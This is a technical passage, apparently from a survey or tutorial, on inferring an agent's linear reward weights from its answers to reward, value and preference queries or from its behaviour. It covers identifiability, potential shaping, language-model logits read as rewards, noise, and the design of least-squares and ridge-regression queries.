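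Guessing the policy can lead to wrong weights without any sign of an error. Suppose the agent's weights are actually 50 for green and 10 for white. Walking from the nearer white cell to green is worth 10 + 45 = 55, but bumping into the edge forever is worth 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100, so the agent stays on white. The value of both white cells is 100. A tester who assumes that the agent walks to green solves

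0.9 w_green + w_white = 100

0.81 w_green + 1.9 w_white = 100

and gets 10 for white and 100 for green. The tester might check this by computing the best policy for the recovered weights. Walking to green passes the check, because under those weights it is worth exactly as much as staying. But the weight of green is twice what it should be. Under the agent's real policy, both cells have the successor features (0, 10, 0), so their values don't depend on green at all.

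The Bellman inversion avoids this mistake. Q(white, toward green) is 55 and V(green) is 50, or 45 after discounting, so the white reward is 55 − 45 = 10 and the green reward is 50. This works even though the agent would never take that step.

The tester can also choose the policy and ask the agent how much reward it would expect from following that policy. The tester then knows Ψ whatever the weights are, so rank(Φ) queries are again enough. Rupf and colleagues rely on a similar fact when they look for the weights of an unknown task. Their agent runs policies whose successor features it has already learned, so each policy's expected return is a known linear function of the unknown weights. However, they estimate the weights from the rewards observed along the way rather than from the returns, because this gives tighter estimates.

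All the methods require the features and γ. They differ in what else the tester has to know:

| Available answers | What else the tester must know | Queries that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Q and V | Transition probabilities of one action at each chosen state | rank(Φ)(d_max + 1) |
| Only Q, optimal agent | The same | rank(Φ)(A·d_max + 1) |
| Only V, optimal agent | Transition probabilities of every action at each chosen state | rank(Φ)(A·d_max + 1) |
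| V or Q, known policy | The policy, and its transition probabilities at every state it can reach from the chosen ones | rank(Φ) |

The last method therefore needs fewer queries but requires a model of much more of the environment. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes this drawback for a related method that estimates values by simulating the future. Errors in the estimated transition probabilities build up over a number of steps proportional to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99.

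### Wrong discount factors and wrong transition models

Suppose the agent uses γ = 0.9 but the tester assumes 0.95. The white reward then comes out as 44 − 0.95 × 50 = −3.5 instead of −1, and the blue reward as −5 − 47.5 = −52.5 instead of −50. Green is still 50 because it has no next state. In general, if the tester assumes γ′ instead of γ, the error in the recovered reward is

−(γ′ − γ) E[V(s′)].

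The error depends on the value of the next state, not on the reward, so it distorts small rewards most. Here an error of 2.5 changes the blue reward by 5% but makes the white reward 3.5 times as large. Ignoring discounting, the real agent would accept a detour of up to 50 white cells to avoid one blue cell, but the limit calculated from the recovered weights is 15. Assuming a γ that is too small can even change the sign of a reward. With γ = 0.85, the white reward is 44 − 42.5 = 1.5, and the tester would conclude that the agent likes white cells.

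With the successor-feature method, the error can spread to weights that the Bellman inversion recovers correctly. For example, using the two white cells from before and γ = 0.95, the tester gets −3.2 for white and 49.7 for green.

Asking about a second action at the same state can reveal the mistake. The reward of the white cell doesn't depend on the action, so every action must give the same answer. With γ = 0.95, the step toward green gives −3.5, but bumping into the edge gives 38.6 − 0.95 × 44 = −3.2. With γ = 0.9, both give −1. The tester can even solve for γ by requiring the two to be equal:

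44 − 50γ = 38.6 − 44γ,

so γ = 5.4/6 = 0.9. This takes at most two additional queries, one for Q(white, bump) and one for V(white).

The same check can detect a wrong transition model. Suppose the ground is slippery as described above, but the tester assumes every step succeeds. V(white) is 42.68, because the agent sometimes needs several attempts to reach green. The step toward green gives a white reward of 42.68 − 45 = −2.32, but bumping into the edge still gives −1, because its outcome is certain in both models. In general, the error in a recovered reward is at most γ times the probability the model assigns to the wrong next states, times the difference between the highest and lowest values of the states involved. Here the bound is 0.9 × 0.2 × 7.32 = 1.32, which equals the error in the white reward. Random errors in the reported values also carry over into the recovered rewards.

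The check can't detect a wrong γ when two actions lead to the same average next value, because the error affects both equally. If the check does find a difference, the error could be in γ, the transition probabilities or the agent's answers. And if the reward may depend on the action, two actions can have different rewards even when the model is right.

### Rewards from a language model's logits

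A language model's logits resemble answers to value queries. A logit is a number the model computes for each token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary before choosing the next one. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. In *Generalist Reward Models*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) interpret the logits as Q-values and derive a reward from them.

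In their setting, a state is the prompt plus all the tokens so far, and an action is the next token. Adding a token always leads to the same new state, so d_max = 1, and there is no discounting. The role of V goes to the soft value

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s,a),

a smooth version of the maximum. If a state has two possible tokens with logits 1 and 0, for example, its soft value is log(e + 1) = 1.31. The reward of a token is then its logit minus the soft value of the state it leads to:

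r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s′)

If the token that leads to this state has a logit of 2, its reward is 2 − 1.31 = 0.69. This is the same inversion as before with γ = 1. Querying only Q also takes little compute here, because the model computes the logits of all tokens at once.

With γ = 1, the earlier argument for a unique solution no longer works, but responses have a maximum length and no state can occur twice. *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) proves that under these conditions logits and token rewards correspond one to one. Computing a response's rewards from its logits takes time proportional to its length, while computing logits from rewards takes exponential time.

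The formula produces a reward from any logits, even those of an untrained network with random weights, so it doesn't show that the model pursues that reward. The claim of Li and colleagues therefore depends on how the model learned its logits. They build on *IQ-Learn* (2021), a method for inferring rewards from demonstrations by learning Q-values, and prove that training a model to predict the next token solves a problem of this type. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, states that the proof assumes the training text consists of near-optimal demonstrations by an expert, and this is a strong assumption for text from the internet.

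Learning to predict the data also determines Q only up to a constant in each state. As *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* explains, adding the same number to every logit in a state leaves the probabilities unchanged. Adding 5 to both logits in the example raises the soft value to 6.31, so the reward of the token leading there falls from 0.69 to −4.31. The reward of whichever token comes next rises by 5, so the total for the response stays the same. This is a case of potential shaping, a change to the rewards that doesn't affect which policy is best.

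The total reward is easier to interpret. The soft values cancel along a response, leaving the log-probability of the whole response plus the soft value of the prompt. So if two complete responses answer the same prompt, the one with the higher total reward also has the higher probability under the model.

Li and colleagues tested whether such totals agree with human-style preferences. On RM-Bench, a benchmark where a reward model must pick the better of two responses, the rewards from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct were right 70.2% of the time on average. The best of three other methods that needed no extra training reached 64.6% with the same model, and the best of four trained reward models reached 70.1%. Accuracy with the Qwen rewards varied widely by category, with 91.2% on safety but only 53.2% on code. Li and colleagues describe these experiments as initial and warn that training on such rewards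 could amplify the model's existing biases.

In another experiment, they changed the system prompt, the instructions that come before the user's question. On preferences from academic work, the reward was right 76.9% of the time with an academic prompt and 32.0% with one about literature and art. The prompt is part of the state, so a single reward function can cover both cases. But if a tester's features describe only the response, the weights would change with the prompt.

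In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) reach a similar result for fine-tuning on demonstrations. To avoid estimating soft values, they use the model's log-probabilities as token rewards, after subtracting those of a copy saved halfway through training. Without this subtraction, total rewards would favour short responses, because log-probabilities are never positive. In one example, they changed a multiplier from 1.2 to 2.2 in a correct solution to an arithmetic problem. The wrong digit received a low reward, while the rewards of most other tokens hardly changed.

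None of this recovers linear reward weights. *Generalist Reward Models* derives a reward for each token in each context, without features φ or a weight vector w. The weights in a language model's linear final layer aren't reward weights either. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) explains that the logits are the product of a matrix and the model's hidden representation of the text, so each token has its own weight vector. The reward is a logit minus a soft value, which is a nonlinear function of the next hidden representation, so the reward generally isn't linear in the hidden representations.

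To recover w from these rewards, a tester would have to choose features, compute the rewards of enough tokens and solve for the weights. The rewards might lie outside the span of the features, which the tester could check by using more tokens than the rank of the feature matrix. The tester couldn't use a second action as a check, because each token has its own reward. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) assumes that a language model's reward is w·φ(s) for interpretable features. It fits a linear layer on top of a base model, but learns from toxic and non-toxic outputs rather than from Q-values.

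## What can be recovered when only behaviour or choices are seen?

Very different rewards can produce exactly the same behaviour, so the tester asks the agent for numbers instead of simply watching it.

In the extreme case, the reward is zero everywhere. Every action then has value 0, so every policy is optimal and all-zero weights are consistent with any behaviour.

### What an optimal action rules out

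Suppose the tester sees the agent on the white cell step onto green. The discounted feature totals are (0.9, 1, 0) for this step and (0.81, 1.9, 0) for bumping into the edge once and then stepping. If the step is optimal, it must be worth at least as much as the bump:

0.9 w_green + w_white ≥ 0.81 w_green + 1.9 w_white

This simplifies to w_green ≥ 10 w_white. The agent's weights, 50 and −1, satisfy it, but so do 0 and 0, 100 and 5, and −5 and −1. With the last pair, green gives a negative reward, and the agent goes there only because the episode would otherwise continue at −1 per step.

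The weights that satisfy such an inequality form a half-space, the region on one side of a plane through the origin. Building on Ng and Russell, Brown and colleagues describe the weights that fit an observed policy as the intersection of many half-spaces, one for each comparison between an optimal action and an alternative in the same state. Each inequality narrows the set of possible weights but doesn't remove an unknown, as the equation from a reward query can.

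### Potential shaping

Potential shaping, which already came up with language-model logits, changes rewards in a way that no optimal behaviour can expose. Pick any number η(s) for each state and replace the reward with

r(s,a) + η(s) − γ E[η(s′)],

counting η as 0 once the episode has ended. The first step adds η(s₀) − γη(s₁) to the total, the second adds γη(s₁) − γ²η(s₂) after discounting, and so on. Everything cancels except η(s₀), which the agent gets whatever it does. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) with the proof that shaping preserves the optimal policies.

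Let η be 10 on the white cell beside green and 0 elsewhere. Stepping onto green now earns −1 + 10 = 9, and bumping into the edge earns −1 + 10 − 9 = 0. Both Q-values rise by 10, from 44 and 38.6 to 54 and 48.6, so the agent still steps onto green and a tester who only watches it can't notice the change. A tester can detect it by asking for the values, because the Bellman inversion gives 54 − 45 = 9 for the step and 48.6 − 0.9 × 54 = 0 for the bump.

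The difference matters when the environment changes. Suppose someone builds a wall between the white cell and green but leaves a slightly longer way round. The original agent takes the detour. An agent with the shaped rewards gets 9 for every push against the wall, which adds up to 9/(1 − 0.9) = 90, so it stays and pushes. More generally, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, for agents that randomise their actions in a suitable way, a reward learned from behaviour carries over to every small change in the transition probabilities, and to any limits on the agent's behaviour, only if the learner knows the reward up to a constant.

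### The rank condition for one observed policy

Behaviour gives equations instead of inequalities if the agent randomises in a known way. The usual model adds λ times the entropy of the agent's choice to the reward, where entropy is larger the more evenly the agent spreads its probability over the actions. The agent then chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/λ). If λ = 1 and the agent chooses one action three times as often as another, the first action's Q-value is higher by log 3, or about 1.1.

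As with a language model's logits, the probabilities give the differences between Q-values in a state but not their level. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate a theorem that makes this exact. For any list of state values v, only one reward fits both the policy π and v:

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

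The last two terms together form a shaping term. The policy alone leaves one unknown per state. The values, which here include the entropy bonus, determine all of these unknowns.

Linear features can remove this freedom. Let Φ now have one row for each pair of a state and an action, and let Ξ be a matrix whose columns span all the shaping terms. If the agent also obeys constraints, such as a limit on how often it may enter a dangerous area, Ξ gets one more column for the cost in each constraint. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the policy determines the reward exactly if

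rank[Φ, Ξ] = rank(Φ) + rank(Ξ).

The condition is that the only weighted sum of features that can equal a shaping term, a constraint cost or a mixture of them is the sum that is zero everywhere. The theorem also assumes that the constraints can be met, that the agent is optimal for some reward in the span of the features, and that its bonus for randomising keeps every action possible, as entropy does. The weights can then be recovered up to the null space of Φ, as with reward queries. The condition is sufficient but not always necessary, since a constraint that never restricts the agent removes no information about the weights.

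A constant feature in a task that never ends fails the test. For example, a task might have two cells, white and water, and two actions, "stay" and "switch". The features are "water" and a constant 1, with weights −49 and −1, so white earns −1 and water earns −50. With γ = 0.9, setting η = 10 everywhere gives a shaping term of 10 − 9 = 1 for every state and action, which is the constant feature. Φ and Ξ each have rank 2, but together they have rank 3 instead of 4. The missing rank corresponds to the constant's weight. The agent behaves identically whether that weight is −1, 0 or 1,000, but one reward query on the white cell reveals it.

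If episodes can end, behaviour does give some information about the constant. In the coloured world, the agent still walks to green after 6 is added to every cell's reward. Adding 7 instead makes the weights 57 for green and 6 for white, and the agent would then stay on white forever because 57 is less than 10 × 6.

Constraints hide weights in a similar way. In one of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's examples, an agent with λ = 1 has two actions with rewards 0 and 2, and may choose the better one at most 75% of the time. Without the limit it would choose that action 88% of the time, so with the limit it does so exactly 75% of the time. A tester who doesn't know about the limit sees odds of three to one and infers that the rewards differ by 1.1 instead of 2. A tester who knows about it can infer only that the difference is at least 1.1.

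### Watching the agent in more than one environment

A shaping term depends on the transition probabilities and on γ, so a term that leaves behaviour unchanged in one environment may change it in another. Rolland and colleagues therefore observe two agents ("experts") that share a reward but differ in environment or discount factor. Each policy gives an expression for the same reward, with its own unknown values v. Setting the two expressions equal removes the reward and leaves linear equations in 2|S| unknowns, where |S| is the number of states. The reward can be recovered up to a constant if and only if the matrix of these equations has rank 2|S| − 1.

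With k linearly independent features, the weights are also unknown, bringing the number of unknowns to 2|S| + k. If some combination of the features is constant, the reward can be recovered up to a constant if and only if the enlarged matrix has rank 2|S| + k − 1. If no combination is constant, rank 2|S| + k is enough to recover the reward exactly. The tester can compute these ranks before observing any behaviour, but needs accurate transition probabilities because small errors can change a rank.

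Observing two agents with different discount factors in the same environment is sometimes enough to recover the reward up to a constant. The condition is that the differences between the actions' transition matrices, stacked vertically, have rank |S| − 1. On the two-cell board, the difference between "stay" and "switch" has rank 1, as required for two states, so watching the agent once with γ = 0.9 and once with γ = 0.5 would reveal everything except the constant.

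Some rewards cannot be identified from behaviour, however many agents the tester watches. Suppose the state includes the weather, which changes regardless of what anyone does. In every environment, a bonus for rain then adds the same amount to every policy's value. Rolland and colleagues prove that, without restrictions on the reward, no number of experts is enough to identify it when the state contains such a variable. A reward query about a rainy state does not have this problem, because the answer includes the bonus.

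A tester who can build environments is in a better position. Amin and Singh study this case in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). According to Brown and colleagues, Amin and Singh's method finds the reward to within ε with a number of queries that grows like log|S| + log(1/ε). But each query returns the agent's entire optimal policy in a new environment, which is far more than one number.

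### Prior assumptions and finite data

When many rewards fit, the tester can prefer simple ones. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, do this for rewards that may change over time, which adds unknowns at every time step. They prove that one of their methods finds the reward with the fewest changes, and does so in polynomial time. It works backwards from the last step, extends each interval for as long as a single reward explains the policy, and then starts a new one.

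Shehab and colleagues' other method doesn't require the features to be known. It puts each time step's rewards into a column of a matrix and searches for a matrix of low rank, since the rank is the number of features needed. Minimising the rank is hard, so they minimise the sum of the matrix's singular values, a standard substitute. In a 5×5 gridworld with a home cell and a water cell, this recovered both features, although they had to align the result with the true features before comparing them. The method finds the span of the features, and many sets of features and weights produce the same span.

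These results need a lot of data. The experiment on changing rewards had five true changes, and the method found all of them from the exact policy or from 8 million trajectories. It found an average of 3.5 from 1 million trajectories and 1.1 from 200,000. As with sparse weights, the answer is wrong if the agent's reward isn't the simplest one that fits.

In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove that the squared error in the weights falls like 1/n with n trajectories, for linear rewards, tasks of fixed length and agents with an entropy bonus. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many trajectories. They also show that no method can beat this rate, up to logarithmic factors, when transitions are deterministic and the model is correct. Unlike earlier guarantees for the weights, theirs does not require the data to cover all states.

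The error measure in this theorem counts changes to the reward weights more heavily when they affect behaviour more. Changes that don't affect behaviour at all must be excluded first, because they can't be detected with any amount of data. One example is a change to the weight of a constant feature in a task of fixed length. The paper is purely theoretical, so how well the rates describe practical problems remains open.

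### Preferences between trajectories

The tester can also show the agent two trajectories, A and B, and ask which it prefers. Write F(A) and F(B) for their discounted feature totals. If the agent prefers B, then

w·(F(B) − F(A)) > 0,

which is again a half-space. Doubling the weights changes no answer, so preferences can reveal at most the direction of w. They can still reveal more than behaviour. In the two-cell task, for instance, a comparison between a short trajectory and a long one depends on the weight of the constant, which cancels only when the lengths are equal.

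Well-chosen questions quickly narrow down the direction of the weights. Suppose there is no discounting, and the tester knows that white and blue cells both have negative weights and that a blue cell is between 0 and 96 times as bad as a white one. The agent's actual weights are −1 for white and −50 for blue. Asked to choose between one blue cell and 48 white ones, the agent chooses the white cells, since −48 is better than −50, so the ratio must be above 48. Comparisons at 72, 60, 54 and 51 lower the upper limit to 51, and a comparison of two blue cells with 99 white ones raises the lower limit to 49.5. These six answers shrink the range from 96 to 1.5. Each further answer halves it again, but the range never shrinks to a single ratio unless the agent reports an exact tie. With k weights, there are k − 1 ratios to find.

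Brown and colleagues claim that a logarithmic number of preferences is enough to approximate the set of weights that would pass the tester's alignment check, even when the trajectories are randomly generated. The claim rests on an earlier result that random half-spaces shrink the volume of the remaining set exponentially. Exponential shrinkage requires each answer to remove a roughly fixed share of what is left, as in the search above.

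Random comparisons don't generally halve the set of weights consistent with the answers. With two weights, the direction of w is a point on a circle. If the comparisons are spread evenly over all directions, a wrong direction at angle θ from the right one agrees with a random comparison with probability 1 − θ/π. Averaged over the circle, a share of 1/(m + 1) of the directions remains after m comparisons. Reaching 1% therefore takes 99 random comparisons, but only seven that each halve the set. Comparisons of real trajectories can narrow the set even more slowly, because their feature differences may hardly vary in some directions. A small remaining volume isn't always enough to recover the weights either, since a long, thin set can still leave one weight almost unknown.

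### Why sampled actions can't certify a policy

Everything so far assumed that the agent optimises some reward. Brown and colleagues also consider a tester who assumes nothing about the policy and can only sample its actions. They prove that this tester cannot be certain from any finite number of samples that the policy is optimal for the tester's reward, even with finitely many states and actions.

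The proof uses an agent that acts at random. If one of four actions is optimal in a state, this agent picks it n times in a row with probability (1/4)^n, which is tiny for large n but never zero. Rarer mistakes are much harder to catch. A policy that errs on average once in a thousand choices passes 1,000 checks in the same state with probability 0.37, and the tester needs about 3,000 checks to catch it with 95% probability.

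The result does not apply if the tester can see the action probabilities directly, because the tester can then check a finite number of states one by one. Assuming the agent is rational does not help on its own, since every policy is optimal for the all-zero reward.

The table compares the kinds of answer for a tester who knows the features and the environment.

| Answers | What they determine | How many are needed |
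|---|---|---|
| Weights | The weights | One report of w |
| Rewards | The reward of every state, and the weights up to the null space of Φ | rank(Φ) |
| Values (Q and V) | The same as rewards | At most rank(Φ)(d_max + 1), or rank(Φ) if the tester knows the policy |
| Preferences between trajectories | At most the direction of the weights, to a chosen precision | Logarithmic in the precision if each answer removes a fixed share of the remaining set |
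| Action probabilities, known entropy bonus | The reward up to shaping, or exactly if the rank condition holds | The whole policy, in one or more environments |
| Sampled actions, same kind of agent | The same as action probabilities, but only approximately | Squared error in the weights falls like 1/n with n trajectories |
| Sampled actions, unrestricted policy | Estimates of the action probabilities | No finite number certifies that the policy is optimal |

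## What changes when the answers are noisy?

With exact answers, three reward queries are enough for the coloured world. If each answer contains a random error of about 2, it takes 48 queries to learn every cell's reward to within about 0.5. Brown and colleagues discuss noise in only one sentence, where they say that linear regression can then estimate the agent's weights efficiently. Regression works, but the rank of Φ no longer gives the number of queries needed.

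### Least squares and its error

Suppose the tester asks n reward queries, some of them perhaps about the same state. Answer i is

yᵢ = φ(sᵢ)·w + ηᵢ,

where ηᵢ is the error. Least squares picks the weights ŵ that minimise the sum of the squared differences between yᵢ and φ(sᵢ)·ŵ. Setting the derivative with respect to each weight to zero gives

G ŵ = Φ_sampleᵀ y, with G = Φ_sampleᵀ Φ_sample,

where Φ_sample has one row per query. If its rank is k, then G has an inverse and ŵ = G^(-1) Φ_sampleᵀ y. If some features are weighted sums of others, the tester first drops columns, as with exact answers.

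Substituting y = Φ_sample w + η shows how far off the estimate is:

ŵ − w = G^(-1) Φ_sampleᵀ η

If the errors average zero, the estimate is right on average. If they also share one variance σ² and are uncorrelated, their covariance matrix is σ²I, and the covariance matrix of the estimate is

G^(-1) Φ_sampleᵀ (σ²I) Φ_sample G^(-1) = σ²G^(-1).

The predicted reward of a state s then has variance σ²φ(s)ᵀG^(-1)φ(s). The errors don't have to follow a normal distribution for this.

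In the coloured world, G is diagonal, and its diagonal entries are the number of times the tester asked about each colour. The estimated weight of a colour is the average of the answers about it, and its variance is σ² divided by the number of those answers. With σ = 2 and 16 answers about blue, the standard error of blue's estimated weight is 2/√16 = 0.5.

A tester who doesn't know σ² can estimate it by dividing the sum of squared residuals by n − k. This requires more than k answers, because some weight vector fits any k answers with independent rows exactly, however wrong the answers are.

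The assumptions can fail in ways that more data won't fix. A deterministic neural network makes the same error each time it gets the same question, so repeating the question adds no information. The tester would have to ask about other states and hope that the errors there are unrelated. If the agent adds 2 to every answer, all three colour weights come out 2 too high, and nothing looks wrong in the residuals. Unequal error variances are easier to handle if the tester knows them, since dividing each equation by the standard deviation of its error makes the variances equal.

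### Two matrices of rank 2

In the example of red tiles and lava, suppose the lava feature is the share of the tile that lava covers. The tester asks about a red tile without lava and a red tile that is one-tenth lava. Their rows are (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), so the rank is 2 and exact answers would give both weights. The lava weight is ten times the difference between the two answers. If the answers have independent errors with standard deviation 1, the error in the difference has standard deviation √2, and the error in the lava weight has standard deviation of about 14.1. If the second tile were instead fully covered by lava and not red, its row would be (0, 1), and the error in the lava weight would have standard deviation 1.

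An error of 14 is enough to hide what the agent cares about. If the true weights are 0 for red and −10 for lava, and the errors are normally distributed, the estimated lava weight is positive about 24% of the time. To reduce the error in this estimate to 1, the tester would have to ask about each of the two red tiles 200 times.

The *singular values* of Φ_sample measure this problem. They are the square roots of the eigenvalues of G, one for each of k perpendicular directions in the space of weights. Changing the weights by one unit in a direction with singular value τ changes the list of answers by a length of τ, and the estimate's standard error in that direction is σ/τ. For the two red tiles, the singular values are 1.416 and 0.071, so the standard errors are 0.7 and 14.2. If a singular value is 0, its direction is in the null space and the error there is unlimited.

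The *condition number* is the largest singular value divided by the smallest, here about 20. It limits how much relative errors can grow. If the vector of errors is 1% as long as the vector of true answers, the error in the weights is at most about 20% as long as the true weight vector. For the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), the condition number is 1.

Condition numbers depend on units. If the tester measures lava in tenths of a tile, the second row becomes (1, 1) and the condition number falls to 2.6. The error in the lava weight falls from 14.1 to 1.41, but the weight also changes from −10 to −1, so the tester knows no more than before. The variance of a predicted reward doesn't change with the units, so it is a better guide than the condition number.

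The rank counts every singular value above 0, while an *effective rank* counts only those large enough to matter. Of the several definitions, a simple one for this problem counts the directions in which the standard error is at most some target ε, which are those with singular value τ ≥ σ/ε. With σ = 1 and ε = 2, the threshold is 0.5 and the two red tiles have effective rank 1. Repeating every query m times multiplies the singular values by √m, so asking about each tile 51 times raises the effective rank to 2. Repetition cannot raise a singular value of 0.

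### Which states to ask about, and how often

The covariance σ²G^(-1) depends on the questions but not on the answers, so the tester can plan all the queries before asking the first one. Let ξ(s) be the share of the n queries that go to state s, and let M be the sum of ξ(s)φ(s)φ(s)ᵀ over all states. Then G = nM, and the variance of the predicted reward at s is

(σ²/n) d(s), where d(s) = φ(s)ᵀM^(-1)φ(s).

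For any plan, the largest d(s) is at least k, because the average of d(s) over the queries, Σ ξ(s)d(s), is the trace of M^(-1)M, which is k.

Kiefer and Wolfowitz (1960), in *The Equivalence of Two Extremum Problems*, proved that some plan reaches this limit. They showed that three conditions on a plan are equivalent: it maximises the determinant of M, it minimises the largest d(s), and its largest d(s) is exactly k. Shifting a small share α of the queries to one state s changes the logarithm of the determinant by about α(d(s) − k). At the maximum no shift can increase it, so d(s) ≤ k for every s. The logarithm of the determinant is also concave in the plan, so a plan that no small shift improves is the best overall.

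If Φ has rank r < k, the tester can work in the r-dimensional space that the rows span, as Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, point out. The best plan therefore holds the worst prediction variance to

rank(Φ)σ²/n.

To get a standard error of at most ε in every state, the tester needs n ≥ rank(Φ)σ²/ε² queries. In the coloured world with σ = 2 and ε = 0.5, this is 3 × 4/0.25 = 48. When the best plan uses only as many states as there are weights, it splits the queries equally among those states, so each colour here gets 16. The marsh cell gets none, but its predicted reward is more accurate than the others because it is the average of the white and blue estimates, which has half the variance of either.

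With least squares, the tester needs at least 48 queries, and many more if the queries are poorly chosen. If the tester asks about green, white and marsh equally often, the blue reward has to be estimated as twice the marsh reward minus the white reward. The variance of that estimate is 15σ²/n instead of 3σ²/n, so reaching the same accuracy for blue would take 240 queries. If the tester samples cells at random and only one in a hundred is blue, collecting 16 answers about blue takes 1,600 samples on average.

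If the errors are normally distributed, a standard error of 0.5 means that a given estimate is within 0.5 of the truth only 68% of the time. To raise that to 95%, the tester needs 62 answers per colour, or 186 in total. For a 95% chance that all three estimates are within 0.5 at once, the tester needs 92 per colour, or 276 in total.

The theorem covers only the states used to choose the plan. If the two red tiles are the only states, the best plan is to ask about each equally often, and with two queries both predictions have variance σ² despite the bad condition number. But the predicted reward of a lava tile that isn't red has variance 200σ². Checking that a new state's row lies in the span of the old rows was enough with exact answers, but with noisy ones the tester also has to compute φ(s′)ᵀG^(-1)φ(s′).

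### How many different states the plan needs

A plan may assign 0.37 of a query to some state. Rounding every number up adds at most one query per state used, so it helps if the plan uses few states. Kiefer and Wolfowitz note that rounding makes very little difference when n is large. For smaller n, Lattimore and colleagues give two bounds on the number of distinct states. At least one best plan uses at most r(r + 1)/2 states, where r is the rank. There is also a plan with at most 4r log log r + 16 states whose worst variance is at most twice the minimum. For r = 100, the bounds are 5,050 and 627. The second bound is smaller only from about r = 9, so it doesn't help on a board with three colours.

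The number of steps needed to find the second kind of plan is roughly proportional to the number of states times r², as with pivoted QR. The computation requires the features of every state. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) deals with sets of options that may be too large to list, and uses a known algorithm that needs only a procedure for finding the best option under given weights. With about r² log r calls to that procedure, the algorithm finds a plan with r distinct queries whose worst variance is within a factor of order √r of the minimum.

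Lattimore and colleagues also cover errors that are not random. If every answer may be off by up to β, their near-best plan keeps every predicted reward within β√(2r) of the truth. With r = 100 and β = 1, the bound is about 14. Repeating the questions doesn't shrink it, because a fixed error doesn't average out. The same kind of error arises when no weighting of the features gives the agent's exact reward.

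### Optimal design in reward learning

D-optimal design maximises the determinant of M, and G-optimal design minimises the worst prediction variance. A tester who cares about the weights themselves may prefer E-optimal design, which maximises the smallest eigenvalue of M and so minimises the variance of the estimated weights in the worst direction. Suppose there are only two states, with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0.5). The D-optimal plan splits the queries equally, and the variances of the two weights are 2σ²/n and 8σ²/n. The E-optimal plan gives the second state 80% of the queries, which makes both variances 5σ²/n. Unlike the D-optimal plan, the E-optimal plan depends on the units of the features.

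In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use E-optimal design to learn a linear reward from feedback on segments of an agent's trajectories. In one version, the feedback is the segment's total reward plus noise. If the transitions are known, the reward their method loses while learning over N episodes of H steps grows like k√(HN), up to logarithmic factors. They prove that no method can do much better. To their surprise, splitting each episode into more segments hardly helps.

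Yes-or-no feedback on a segment carries little information when the segment's total reward is far from zero, because the answer is nearly always the same. With this feedback, the loss contains the factor exp(H r_max/2m), where H is the number of steps, m is the number of segments and r_max is the largest possible reward per step. Liu and colleagues prove that this factor is unavoidable. For 20 steps and r_max = 1, it is about 22,000 with one segment and 2.7 with ten. The loss also grows like √m, but that factor is only 3.2 times larger with ten segments than with one. These results are about lost reward rather than errors in the weights, but they suggest asking for numbers where the agent can give them.

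Most recent work on design for reward learning concerns comparisons, because that is what people usually provide when they train language models. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback* chooses comparisons by D-optimal design, using the difference between two options' features in place of φ(s). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the statistics of this kind of training, describes methods that choose whole batches of comparisons in a similar way, and one that also chooses the annotators. According to the survey, these methods often rely on local approximations to the reward model, and nobody has fully studied how good those approximations are.

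The approximation is necessary because the information in a comparison depends on the unknown weights. In the usual logistic model, the agent prefers option B with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x is B's reward minus A's. The information is proportional to p(1 − p), which falls from 0.25 when the rewards are equal to 0.0066 when they differ by 5, about 38 times less. A tester therefore needs a rough idea of the weights to choose good comparisons, and has a reason to adapt the questions to earlier answers. That reason doesn't apply to reward queries with constant noise, because the information in them doesn't depend on the weights.

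### Ridge regression and the bias it adds

When some singular values are tiny, the tester may prefer an estimate that is slightly wrong on average to one that swings wildly. Ridge regression adds a penalty of λ times the squared length of the weights to the sum that least squares minimises. The solution is

ŵ = V^(-1) Φ_sampleᵀ y, with V = G + λI.

For any λ > 0, V has an inverse, even if the features depend on one another. The average error of the estimate is no longer zero but

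−λV^(-1)w,

and its covariance is σ²V^(-1)GV^(-1). In a direction with singular value τ, ridge regression multiplies the least-squares estimate by τ²/(τ² + λ). It barely changes what the tester has measured well and pulls the rest toward zero.

With λ = 0.1, the standard deviation of the lava weight for the two red tiles falls from 14.1 to 0.67. But if the true weights are 0 and −10, the average estimate of the lava weight is −0.5 instead of −10. The typical total error, the square root of the average squared error, still falls from 14.1 to 9.5. However, a tester who reports only the estimate and its standard deviation would conclude that lava carries hardly any penalty, even though the two answers contain almost no information about lava.

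When the queries are well designed, the penalty can add more error than it removes. With 16 answers about green, σ = 2 and λ = 1, the green estimate is 16/17 of the average answer. The penalty reduces the estimate's standard deviation only from 0.5 to 0.47, but makes the estimate 2.9 too low on average.

A Bayesian interpretation shows why λ = 1 is a bad choice here. The ridge estimate is the posterior mean if the errors are normal and each weight has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance σ²/λ. With σ = 2 and λ = 1, the prior standard deviation is 2, so a weight of 50 is 25 standard deviations from zero. A tester who expects weights around 50 should set the prior standard deviation to 50, which gives λ = 4/2,500 = 0.0016 and lowers the green estimate by only 0.005.

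### Confidence ellipsoids

Rupf and colleagues use ridge regression to estimate an agent's task from rewards, and surround the estimate with a set of plausible weights:

(w − ŵ)ᵀV(w − ŵ) ≤ β²

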